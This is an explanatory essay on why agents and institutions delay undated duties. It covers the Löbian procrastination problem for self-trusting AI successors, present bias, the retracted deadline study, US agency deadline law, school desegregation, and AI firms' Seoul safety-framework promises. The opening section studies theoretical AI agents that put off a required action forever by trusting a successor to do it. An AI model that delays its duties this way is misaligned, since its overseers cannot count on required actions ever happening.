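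Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent is weaker than knowing that everything it proves is true, but it is enough for standing duties such as "do not destroy the world". Suppose the successor proves that nothing ever destroys the world, and this is false. Then something destroys it at a particular time, and a finite calculation can show this, provided that a computer could in principle simulate the world. The result of that calculation could also be proved in the successor's theory, which would make the theory inconsistent. So if the theory is consistent, what the successor proved must be true.

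A proof that somebody will press the button one day has no such protection, because "press eventually" is a liveness property, which no finite delay can violate. A standing duty or a dated one can be broken at a definite time, and one agent can therefore safely rely on another to keep it.

One drawback of Fallenstein's design, according to *Vingean Reflection*, is that the agent wants to rewrite itself every time it examines its own code, because each version trusts the next theory but not its own. Another design, model polymorphism, lets an agent trust an exact copy of itself about future decisions but not about the present one. *Vingean Reflection* reports that both designs escape the paradox, but an earlier and more trusting chain by Marcello Herreshoff does not.

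Discounting makes acting later worth less. Suppose pressing the button at step *t* is worth 0.9ᵗ. Pressing now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9, so no sound proof can show that waiting is as good, and the agent presses at once. Fallenstein and Soares use discounting more generally. If the weights on all future steps add up to a finite total, everything after a late enough step can change the result only by a tiny, known amount. A finite calculation can then refute a false claim that one plan is at least as good as another, just as it can refute a false claim about a standing duty.

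Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't remove the paradox. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even when that program consults the oracle itself. Suppose each agent must press if the oracle gives a probability below 1 that a later agent will press, and may do as it likes otherwise. Let *Bᵢ* be the probability that agent *i* or a later agent presses. If *Bᵢ* were below 1, *Bᵢ₊₁* would be too, so agent *i* would have to press, which would make *Bᵢ* equal to 1. The oracle must therefore always answer 1. But then no agent has to press, and the oracle remains consistent even if none does, because each answer of 1 depends only on the next. Discounting would probably help here too, since a press would be worth less the longer it was delayed.

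Today's AI systems don't choose their actions by proving theorems about their successors, and no real chain of handovers is infinite. Fallenstein and Soares concede that their agents are unrealistic, but reply that the informal argument needs only enough trust in a successor's reasoning, and that a probabilistic system Paul Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle fails in almost the same way. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the worry about self-trust to the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which Löb's theorem makes inconsistent once an agent can reason about itself. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on one of these logics, and the paper offers two replacements. These results are about models and don't show how often real agents delay for this reason. In a finite setting, the same pattern of trust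 usually causes a long delay, and it causes complete failure only if the last agent doesn't know that it is the last.

### When pressing later earns more

In the original puzzle, the agent can wait if it proves that waiting is as good as acting. If a consistent agent had to prove that waiting was better, it would press the button immediately, but it would also reject any change to its program that was only as good as the default.

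This remedy fails if pressing at step *t* earns *t*, because pressing one step later always earns more. The agent therefore keeps waiting and earns nothing. Predicting its own behaviour doesn't help. If it expects to press later, it should wait, and if it expects never to press, it should press now. No plan can satisfy both conditions at every step.

The gains from waiting can be tiny. If pressing at step *t* earns a reward of 1 − 1/2ᵗ, an agent at step 10 could already get 99.9% of the upper limit, but it would still wait. A developer is in the same position if it promises to publish its safety plan once the plan is as good as possible, because another month of work can always improve it a little.

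Discounting solves this version only if the reward grows slowly enough. With a discount of 10% a step, a reward of *t* is worth *t* × 0.9ᵗ, which peaks at about 3.5 at steps 9 and 10, so the agent presses. If the reward grows by 20% a step, it gains about 8% a step even after the discount, and the agent waits forever. With a fixed last step, the agent always presses at that step. An agent can also choose its own stopping point, but any choice is arbitrary, and waiting one more step would have earned more.

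### Costs that feel smaller tomorrow

A person with no successor and nothing to gain from waiting can still put off an unpleasant task. In *Rational procrastination*, the philosopher Schwarz describes Professor Procrastinate, who has an important phone call to make and has spent the week playing the computer game Farmville. He values present pleasure above future pleasure, and a few more hours' delay hardly matters to the call, so by his own standards he should play a little longer. By late afternoon the same reasoning applies again.

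In 1999 the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later*, analysed this tendency, which they call present bias. Leaving aside ordinary discounting, a person on day *t* values a plan at

U*ₜ* = u*ₜ* + β(u*ₜ₊₁* + u*ₜ₊₂* + … + u*_T*)

where u is how good or bad each day is and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on everything after today. A person with β = 1 has no present bias.

The bias reverses a person's choices as a date approaches. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of choosing between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. With β = 0.7, someone deciding in February discounts the seven hours to 4.9 and the eight to 5.6, so she chooses the seven. On 1 April the seven hours count in full while the eight still feel like 5.6, so she postpones the work and does an extra hour. O'Donoghue and Rabin present this as common experience, separate from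 the experiments on human delay.

Now suppose a task takes 6 units of effort today and 1 more for each day of delay, and β is again 0.7. The agent must finish by day 10, and it assumes that if it doesn't act today, it will act tomorrow.

| Day | Cost of acting today | Felt cost of acting tomorrow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 | Wait |
| 1 | 7 | 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 | Wait |
| 5 | 11 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 | Wait |
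| 9 | 15 | 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 | Wait |
| 10 | 16 | No later day available | Act |

Without the deadline, the agent would wait forever. The rising cost gives it no reason to start, and waiting grows more tempting because the felt saving rises from 1.1 on day 0 to 3.8 on day 9. The deadline does make the agent act, but at a cost of 16 instead of 6. A later deadline raises the cost for an agent like this, from 9 with a deadline on day 3 to 36 with one on day 30.

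The agent's mistake is about its own future behaviour. O'Donoghue and Rabin call such a person naive, and they call a person who correctly predicts her own bias sophisticated. A sophisticated agent can work backwards from the same day-10 deadline:

- It knows that it will act on day 10 if it hasn't done so before. From any earlier day, the cost of 16 feels like 11.2.
- On days 6 to 9, acting costs between 12 and 15, so it would wait.
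- On day 5, acting costs 11, which is less than 11.2, so it would act.
- From any day before that, the cost of 11 on day 5 feels like 7.7. It would therefore wait on days 2 to 4, when acting costs between 8 and 10, and act on day 1, when acting costs 7.
- On day 0, acting costs 6 and waiting until day 1 feels like 4.9, so it waits.

The agent that knows about its bias finishes on day 1 at a cost of 7. It has the same bias as the naive agent, so the difference of 9 comes entirely from that knowledge.

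Most people are probably somewhere between fully naive and fully sophisticated. In *Choice and Procrastination*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) studied people who know that they have the bias but underestimate it. With no deadline, fully sophisticated people may delay for a short time but not indefinitely. For anyone even slightly naive, there is some set of tasks that they will put off forever. In practice, external deadlines can stop this, and so can learning, if the person notices that she never carries out her plans. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that people learn this slowly and don't apply the lesson from one situation to the next.

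They also found that offering a better option can lead a person to do nothing. Suppose a developer with β = 0.7 can publish a basic safety plan, which costs 2 to write and then brings a benefit of 1 a day. If the developer waits a day, it bears the cost of 2 tomorrow and loses a day's benefit. It weighs that total loss of 3 as 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 today, which is more than the cost of 2 for writing the plan now, so it publishes today.

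Now add a thorough plan that takes 10 units of effort and brings 3 units of benefit a day. If the benefits last for months, the thorough plan is clearly better, and the developer drops the basic one. But waiting a day to write the thorough plan feels like 0.7 × (10 + 3) = 9.1, which is less than 10, so a naive developer decides to start tomorrow. It makes the same decision every day and publishes neither plan. More important goals can make this worse because they encourage people to choose more ambitious plans, which take more effort to begin.

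### Waiting to learn something

Waiting can also be right, even for a developer with no present bias. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its model's safeguards that has one of two equally likely causes, each needing a different repair. Either repair costs 6 today and 1 more for each day of delay. If the developer acts today and guesses the cause wrongly, it must pay another 6 for the right repair, so acting today costs 9 on average. If a test will identify the cause by tomorrow, waiting costs 7 and saves 2 on average. The saving falls to 1 if the test takes two days and to zero if it takes three.

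The calculation changes if nobody knows when the result will come. Suppose it arrives on any given day with probability *p*. Waiting another day adds a loss of 1 but, if the result arrives, avoids the average loss of 3 from a wrong guess. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if 3*p* is more than 1, which means *p* must be above one third.

The prospect of learning more is a reason to wait only if the information could change what the developer does. If an incident has two possible causes and both call for the same repair, a test to tell them apart is no reason to wait. Waiting also makes sense only if acting now would be hard to correct later. A developer can send a preliminary incident report today and amend it next week, so not knowing the cause is a poor reason to delay the report, though it may be a good reason to delay the repair.

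Waiting can also be right when the effort a task takes varies from day to day. Suppose a task takes 2 units of effort on a quiet day and 10 on a busy one, both kinds of day are equally likely, and each day of delay is as bad as 1 more unit of effort. On a busy day, the agent should wait, because a quiet day will come in two days on average, making the average total 4 units instead of 10. It should then act on the first quiet day, and the chance that it is still waiting after ten days is about one in a thousand.

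In another paper, on incentives for procrastinators, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) consider someone who wants an agent to do such a task when the agent's costs vary. If she knows how likely each cost is, she can always design incentives that produce the most efficient timing. If only the agent knows this, she can still do so for an agent without present bias, but often can't for a procrastinator. An agent who says "this is a bad week" may be telling the truth, but a procrastinator would say the same thing. Her best available incentives then usually include a penalty that grows with the delay.

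### How an observer could tell the difference

The three causes leave different traces if the observer can ask questions and watch for long enough.

| | Trust in a successor | Present bias | Waiting for information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for not acting today | Somebody will do it later | Tomorrow will be easier | A particular result is due |
| Planned date | None, or it depends on someone else | Moves back as it approaches | Follows the result |
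| What leads to action | Learning that nobody else will act | Less effort today, or a deadline | The result arrives |

The best time for an observer to ask an agent why it is waiting is before the wait begins. An agent with a good reason to wait can explain what it expects to learn, when, and how each possible answer would change its decision. If it gets the answer and still doesn't act, the missing information probably wasn't the reason for the delay. An agent that relies on a successor can name that person or program, and the observer can ask whether the successor intends to do the work or also expects someone else to do it.

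One missed date is weak evidence of present bias, since test results can be late and people misjudge how long work will take. The evidence is stronger when an agent keeps postponing the date by the same interval without learning anything in between.

Offering a binding early date can also help. An agent waiting for a result has good reason to refuse any date before the result is due. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's model, people who know that they procrastinate may want to bind themselves, while those who don't know it see no need to.

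The causes can also occur together, and the hardest case is an agent that always has one more result to wait for. In AI, another evaluation or a newer model is usually about to arrive, and each can be a real reason to wait a little longer. The developer with the flawed safeguards could be in this position if a second, more precise test followed the first. It should make the repair once the remaining tests would save less than the delay would lose, even though it would still learn something from them.

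## Do people and public bodies put off duties that have no date?

People do put off tasks that have no date, but the evidence that a deadline makes them finish is weaker than commonly believed. In September 2026 the journal *Psychological Science* retracted the best-known experiment on the subject. Several other experiments found that extra deadlines made no difference or reduced how much work people finished. US federal agencies have missed about half of the deadlines that Congress set for them, but a date still matters because it changes what a court can do about the delay.

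### The retracted study

Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, tested whether deadlines help and who should set them. In one experiment, 99 professionals on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had to write three short papers. One class had a deadline at the end of each third of the course. In the other, each student chose three binding dates at the start and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day of delay. The class with assigned deadlines got better grades, averaging about 89 against 86.

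In the other experiment, 60 people had three weeks to correct three nonsensical texts, each with 100 planted errors. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. A third of them had to hand in one text a week, a third chose their own dates, and a third had a single deadline on the last day. People with weekly deadlines found 136 errors on average, people with the single deadline found 71, and people who chose their own dates fell in between. For two decades this was the standard evidence that deadlines prevent procrastination and that people set their own deadlines badly.

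Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, who run the blog Data Colada, later examined the original data files. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (2026), they reported that 18 of the 20 people with the single deadline in the proofreading file had a "twin" with exactly the same score on each of the three texts. Scores on one text barely predicted scores on the next, although the tasks were nearly identical. Most people give a round number when they estimate how many minutes they spent on something, but only 12% of the estimates in the file were round. The researchers concluded that somebody had tampered with the data or made them up.

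*Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* (2026), their follow-up post, examined the data from the course. Of the 49 students who chose their own dates, 13 had final grades that didn't match the average of their marks. All the differences were whole numbers, and 12 of the 13 supported a claim that students who spread out their own deadlines did about as well as students with fixed ones. Without these differences, the claim fails. The gap between the two classes doesn't depend on them, but the experiment assigned whole classes to the two conditions, so the classes may have differed for other reasons.

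Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026) reports that Wertenbroch asked for the retraction and called the evidence of tampering convincing. According to Simonsohn and colleagues, he never had access to the data. In *An Update* (2026), Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that neither his records nor his memory could explain them.

A failed replication had prompted the inquiry. Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance"*, repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people at a US university, doubling the pay and the penalty. The three groups did about equally well on errors found, days late and money earned. Only about four in ten participants handed in all three texts, whereas the original paper implied that all of its participants had. A nearly identical run with 120 people a year earlier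 gave the same result. FORRT's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists no other attempt.

The replication is strong evidence against the famous effect but can't exclude a small one. Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size to detect effects as large as those in the original data. That effect was bigger, relative to the spread of the scores, than the height difference between men and women. With about 40 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest benefit. The group with imposed deadlines handed in the most texts, 52%, but its lead could be due to chance.

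One part of the original finding held up. About nine in ten participants who could set themselves binding early deadlines did so, although missing one would cost them money. In *Response to Data Colada Posts 138 139*, Wertenbroch accepts that the data problems invalidate the paper's key findings, but points out that other research has also found demand for such commitments. Many people evidently believe that deadlines help them, but the experiments give little support to that belief.

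### Extra deadlines before a final one

Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, found that deadlines can do harm. They gave 197 students two weeks to alphabetize up to three lists of 150 or 200 words, and paid $15 for each correct list. Some students had only the final deadline, others had evenly spaced deadlines for each list, and a third group could set their own. A student who missed the deadline for a list earned nothing for that list.

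Students with only the final deadline completed 47.0% of the lists, compared with 40.6% for those with imposed deadlines and 36.8% for those who could choose their own. Only the gap between the highest and lowest figures is large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. In a simpler version, 81 students had one week to complete a single list. Of those who could set an earlier deadline, 57% completed it, compared with 46% of the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

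Many students with early deadlines started just before them, made mistakes, and ran out of time. The software showed that there were mistakes but not where they were. A student who gave up on one list usually gave up on the rest. The students with only a final deadline kept finishing lists after the others' early deadlines had passed. Bisin and Hyndman think students overestimated their ability to finish and to try again after a failed attempt. An early deadline also removes the option of waiting for a quiet day.

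Bisin and Hyndman's results also qualify the theory of present bias. They used a questionnaire to estimate which students had the bias. Those students finished later than the rest when they had a single list, but about as early when they had three. Bisin and Hyndman attribute this to self-control that repeated tasks bring out.

Hyndman and Bisin's replication paper describes a similar result from Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), who offered students $95 to log 75 hours of study over five weeks. More than 60% of those with no weekly targets earned the money. About 40% of those who had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks earned it.

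Both experiments compared one deadline with several. Every student had a final date, so neither experiment contradicts the claim that a deadline works better than no deadline. The results count against dividing a dated task into stages with a penalty at each stage, at least when people can't judge how long the work will take. The previous section's argument was about an agent with no final date, unlike a student with two weeks to finish.

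### Experiments with no deadline at all

Two experiments included a group with no deadline, and their results conflict. In 1992 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students $5 to fill in and return a long questionnaire. Of those given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline, as the simple claim predicts.

Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, found something different. They wrote to 3,276 people from the New Zealand electoral roll and asked each to complete a five-minute online survey, in return for which the researchers would give $10 to charity. Each letter gave a deadline of about a week, a deadline of about a month, or no deadline.

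| Deadline in the letter | People reached | Responses | Response rate | Responses in the first three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,063 | 70 | 6.6% | 34 |
| One month | 1,066 | 59 | 5.5% | 21 |
| None | 1,070 | 89 | 8.3% | 41 |

Knowles and colleagues report that all three response rates differ significantly, but they based the margins of error on only three batches of letters. Comparing the percentages directly gives weaker evidence. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between no deadline and one week about one time in eight, between one week and one month about three times in ten, and between one month and no deadline about one time in ninety. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a one-month deadline did worse than none, but it doesn't show that having no deadline beats a one-week deadline.

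Knowles and colleagues were testing a model in which people forget a task and later remember it. The model predicts that people with no deadline will respond more often because they have unlimited time to remember. But only three responses arrived after the first month, the last on day 145. Most of the no-deadline group's advantage came from people who answered at once or within about three weeks. Knowles and colleagues suggest that the one-month deadline made people feel free to procrastinate. People may read a letter with no date as a request to answer now.

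They also suggest two reasons why their result differs from Tversky and Shafir's. The money went to charity instead of to the person doing the work, and a letter on the kitchen table is itself a reminder. Tversky and Shafir didn't describe their procedure in enough detail for anyone to test these explanations.

People also delay because they forget, which the theories in the previous section leave out. In an experiment by Dmitry Taubinsky, summarised by Knowles and colleagues, 59% of people with a two-day deadline completed a survey, against 42% of people with 21 days. A reminder raised completion by 15 percentage points for the short deadline and 31 for the long one. Someone who has forgotten a duty isn't weighing today's effort against tomorrow's, and a date helps mainly because people can write it in a calendar.

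A short deadline usually produces more action than a long one, and a long deadline can be worse than none. All of these tasks were voluntary. A student who never returned the questionnaire lost $5 but broke no promise, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about duties.

### Grant applications without a closing date

In April 2015 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ended the twice-yearly deadlines for four of its earth science programmes and let researchers apply at any time. *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016) reports that the programmes received 804 proposals in 2014 and 327 in the first 11 months without deadlines. The yearly rate fell by about 56%.

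Procrastination is one explanation for the drop in proposals. Another is that researchers who used to submit a half-finished proposal to meet a deadline now waited until it was ready, as the NSF had hoped. There was no comparison group, and some people may have hurried to meet the last deadline in January 2015 and had nothing left to submit in the spring. The NSF's biology directorate made the same change in 2018. *NSF BIO Shares Updates on 'No Deadline' Policy Metrics* (Charalambakis, 2024) reports that the directorate's proposals also fell and that it went on funding about 20% of them. If the missing proposals had mostly been weak, one might expect the funded share to have risen, though budgets and grant sizes also affect it.

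In a review for the NSF, *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach*, Fox, Chandler and colleagues (2022) examined research on deadlines at work, school and home. They concluded that people generally complete more tasks with deadlines than without. Several rigorous studies supported this, but the tasks were much simpler than writing a grant proposal. The evidence on quality was weak and mixed. The review came out four years before the retraction, but it is still fair to conclude that deadlines probably get more people to finish and that their effect on the quality of the work is unknown.

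### How often US agencies miss their dates

Federal agencies often miss deadlines, though their staff, lawyers and calendars make them less likely than students to forget their duties. *Compelling Compliance* (Sylvester, 2024) reports that US agencies missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines from 1995 to 2014, over half of the total. Its example is the REAL ID Act of 2005, which told federal agencies to stop accepting identity cards below a certain standard within three years. The deadline was postponed repeatedly, and when Sylvester wrote, it was 7 May 2025, 17 years after the original.

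Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, describe agencies that issue required regulations late and sometimes never issue them.

Public bodies can put off duties even without present bias. Mastrodimos (2023) mentions a 1984 hazardous waste statute that gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 44 deadlines. An agency with more dated duties than its staff can handle has to miss some, and it will probably prioritise those that somebody will enforce.

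The figures can't show whether agencies do better with dates than without them, because an analyst can count missed deadlines only for duties that have deadlines. If dated and undated rules were finished at different speeds, the deadlines might not be the reason, since Congress chooses which rules get them and may choose the rules it considers urgent or the agencies it trusts least. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in Administrative Law*, observed that scholars had studied many ways of controlling agencies, such as appointments, budgets and legislative vetoes, but had paid surprisingly little attention to timing.

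Agencies meet almost 80% of the deadlines that courts set, according to R Street's *Federal agencies missed half their congressional deadlines*. The article infers that agencies give court orders a higher priority than deadlines set by Congress, and notes that the groups that sued often check whether the agency complies. A missed statutory deadline often harms only Congress, which in practice can't sue.

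Priority may not explain the whole difference. Court deadlines may also be more realistic, because a judge who sets a new date has usually heard the agency explain how long the work will take. But both explanations suggest that a date works better when someone outside the agency is watching it and can go back to a judge.

### What a court can do about a late agency

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how US agencies make decisions, lets courts "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". It also requires agencies to conclude matters within a reasonable time. That requirement resembles the "reasonable time" that Australian judges allowed for building Larking's fence, and it leaves a judge to decide how long is too long.

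The leading case is *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), which lawyers call *TRAC*. Consumer groups complained that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had spent years without deciding whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds. The federal appeals court in Washington collected six considerations from earlier cases:

1. A "rule of reason" governs the time an agency takes.
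2. If Congress has given a timetable or some other sign of the speed it expects, that can define what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than when the matter is purely economic.
4. The court should consider what other work the agency would have to postpone.
5. It should consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The agency need not have acted in bad faith for its delay to be unreasonable.

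The court left the refund decision and its timing to the FCC, but told the agency to say when it expected to finish and kept the case open until it did. This gave the FCC a dated commitment where it had none, and judges still often use this remedy when a duty has no date.

These factors make suing over an undated duty slow and uncertain. A claimant has to show that the delay is unreasonable, and the agency can reply that it has more important work. No set number of years makes a delay unreasonable. The fifth factor does give claimants an argument, because delay can deprive companies, their competitors and the public of rights and economic opportunities, according to a 1980 judgment quoted in Wu (2025).

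A statutory date removes most of this argument, because the agency either acted by then or didn't. Judges can be severe with agencies that miss one. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* describes a case in which the EPA was six years late with a set of regulations. The court called the delay "egregious", set new deadlines and made clear it would tolerate no more delay. Mastrodimos cites a more unusual order, which an appeals court upheld in 2018. It required the Department of Energy to remove at least a ton of plutonium from South Carolina within two years.

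But courts don't always order an agency to act when it has missed a deadline. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999), a federal appeals court in Denver held that a court must do so if the deadline is a firm one set by statute. The appeals court in Washington has been more cautious. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), it refused to order the Food and Drug Administration to decide faster on a company's generic drugs, even though the agency had plainly missed its 180-day deadline, because moving one company to the front of the queue would only push the others back.

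### Why a broad standing duty is harder to enforce

Any lapse breaches a standing duty, but *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) shows that such a duty can be very hard to enforce. A US statute requires the Bureau of Land Management to manage certain land "so as not to impair" its suitability for preservation as wilderness. An environmental group argued that the Bureau had breached this duty by letting off-road vehicles damage land in Utah.

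The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim without deciding whether the land had suffered. It held that a court can compel action under the 1946 Act only if the action is discrete and the law requires the agency to take it. The statute required the Bureau to achieve a result but let it choose how. It could close trails, put up signs or send out rangers, for example, but no particular step was compulsory. The justices worried that judges who enforced such broad aims would end up supervising an agency's daily work.

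The Court contrasted this with a statute that had given the FCC six months to issue rules on connecting telephone networks. A judge could have ordered the FCC to issue those rules promptly, but could not have dictated their content. The deadline helped, but it mattered more that the statute named a particular act.

An open-ended duty can pass this test if it requires a particular act, such as deciding an application. The claimant must then show that the delay is unreasonable. So the three kinds of duty put different burdens on the claimant.

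| Duty | Example | What the claimant must show | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline duty | Issue rules within six months | The date has passed and the rules haven't appeared | The rules, usually by a new date |
| Open-ended duty | Decide whether customers get refunds | The delay is unreasonable under the *TRAC* factors | A decision or a timetable |
| Broad standing duty | Do not impair the land | The agency failed to take a particular act that the law requires | Only that act |

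The problem with the last duty is its breadth. If the statute had required the Bureau to keep a named trail closed to vehicles, a claimant could have pointed to a specific failure. People who object to the Bureau's management can challenge a particular decision, such as a permit for a vehicle race. But if the damage comes from years of doing too little, there may be no decision to challenge.

*Norton* limits one kind of lawsuit against US federal agencies. It doesn't prevent a regulator from enforcing a standing duty against a company, and it has no force in other countries. Its reasoning is still useful to anyone writing a duty, because a judge must know what act to order before ordering compliance.

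### School desegregation "with all deliberate speed"

In May 1954 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Brown v. Board of Education* that racially segregated public schools were unconstitutional. It left the remedy to a second judgment a year later, known as *Brown II*. The lawyers for the Black families asked for desegregation by September 1955, or September 1956 at the latest. The Court set no date. It required school boards to make "a prompt and reasonable start" and told local federal judges to see that Black children entered desegregated schools "with all deliberate speed". Boards that wanted more time had to show why they needed it.

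The order therefore created an open-ended duty, but a judge supervised each case and the board had to justify any delay. These safeguards made little difference in the South for almost a decade. In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg compiled figures for the eleven states of the former Confederacy.

| School year | Black children who attended school with white children | What had changed |
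|---|---|---|
| 1955–56 | 0.1% | The Court had ordered "all deliberate speed" |
| 1960–61 | 0.2% | |
| 1963–64 | 1.2% | |
| 1964–65 | 2.3% | Congress had passed the Civil Rights Act |
| 1966–67 | 16.9% | The government had made school funding depend on desegregation |
| 1968–69 | 32.0% | The Court had demanded plans that would work "now" |
| 1970–71 | 85.9% | The Court had ordered desegregation "at once" |

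The figures count a Black child as attending school with white pupils even if there were only a few, so they overstate how mixed the schools were. Even so, almost 99% of Black children in these states were still in entirely segregated schools in 1963–64, eight years after the first school year in the table.

Critics of *Brown II* blame its wording. A school board could say it was studying the problem, or propose to desegregate one grade a year, and argue that this was deliberate speed. Families had to sue their districts one by one, often under threat of losing their jobs or worse, and each judge had to decide how much delay was reasonable. In 1964 the Supreme Court declared that the time for "mere 'deliberate speed'" had run out, and in October 1969, in *Alexander v. Holmes County*, it dropped the standard.

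Another explanation is that Southern politicians would have resisted any order. In 1956 about a hundred members of Congress signed a manifesto against the *Brown* decision. Prince Edward County in Virginia closed its public schools for five years rather than integrate them. The justices had foreseen defiance and had no means of their own to overcome it. On this view, Southern states would have ignored even a firm date, and the Court would have lost some of its authority.

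Rosenberg attributes desegregation mainly to money and the other branches of government. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 allowed federal officials to cut off funds to segregated schools, and a 1965 law greatly increased the funds a school could lose. Desegregation then rose from about 2% to 32% in four years, and the "deliberate speed" standard stayed the same for most of that time.

A comparison between regions also suggests that the wording alone was not to blame. The same judgment applied in the border states, such as Maryland and Missouri, where more than half of Black children attended school with white children by 1963–64. An undated order was evidently enough where local officials were willing to carry it out. In the South, where officials were unwilling, the lack of a date gave them an excuse, but they also had other ways to delay.

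The effect of a date alone is harder to judge, because dates and penalties arrived together. The federal officials who controlled the funding set autumn 1967 as their target for desegregating every grade. By the time the Supreme Court demanded action "at once", they had been withholding funds from some districts for several years. The jump from 32% to 86% in two years therefore shows only what a near deadline can achieve when backed by penalties.

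The desegregation of Central High School in Little Rock, Arkansas, gives some idea of what a deadline can do. The school board had a court-approved plan to admit Black students in September 1957, so everyone could see that month whether it had happened. The governor used the National Guard to keep nine students out. President Eisenhower, who had shown little enthusiasm for enforcing *Brown*, sent in the army, and the nine went to school under guard. A year later the governor closed the city's public high schools. The date made the breach obvious and forced the president to respond, but it did not make the governor willing to comply.

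## Have AI companies and governments kept dated promises better than undated ones?

AI companies and governments have kept dated promises somewhat better than undated ones when the promise was to publish a document or finish a specific task. There is little sign that dates improved the documents' content, and governments have sometimes moved dates that became inconvenient. Nobody has run an experiment on this, and the evidence comes from a handful of promises that differ in many ways besides whether they had a date.

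### Frameworks due by the Paris summit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made safety commitments to the British and South Korean governments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework "by the upcoming AI Summit in France", according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks from its models, what level of risk it would find intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that level. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, gives the deadline as 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies signed on 7 February, three days before the deadline.

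By March, a few weeks later, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Status in March 2025 | The sixteen original signatories | The four that joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
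| Draft published | xAI | |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing published | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the deadline can't explain those three. It probably does explain why Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and Cohere, which had almost nine months to write theirs, all published in early February 2025. Five companies in three countries would be unlikely to finish within the same few days if the promise had been undated.

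After the deadline, the number of companies with frameworks stopped growing. There were still twelve in December 2025, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A later copy of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the same six companies as having published nothing. So each company either published around the deadline or published nothing for at least the next ten months. Those that missed the deadline then had only an open-ended duty, and none acted on it. Some may have thought they had no duty to publish, since the commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

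Counting documents is also the most generous way to score the promise. By METR's count, ten of the sixteen companies kept it, at least in draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether each company had done everything the text required, such as setting thresholds for intolerable risk. Nine days after the deadline, it reported that six of the original sixteen had. Meta and xAI fell short even though both had published something. The highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

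Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the French nonprofit SaferAI, scored the contents of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The benchmark is demanding, since those industries have had decades of practice, but a company that copied its best competitor on each criterion would have scored 54%.

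Much of the loss came from the wording. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" a serious step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". They also tended to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them. The documents that met the Seoul deadline were therefore full of open-ended duties, and outsiders struggle to tell whether companies are keeping them. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* could not establish how far Google DeepMind and Meta had put their frameworks into practice.

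Legal deadlines may have done more to improve the contents of companies' safety frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

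### xAI's second date

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the Seoul deadline with an eight-page draft that applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI (2025) left its safety thresholds as "X%", with an example beside each. On a test of practical virology, for instance, the example was 15%, at a time when the best language models scored 35%. The company said it would choose the real figures in a later version, which it planned to release "within three months".

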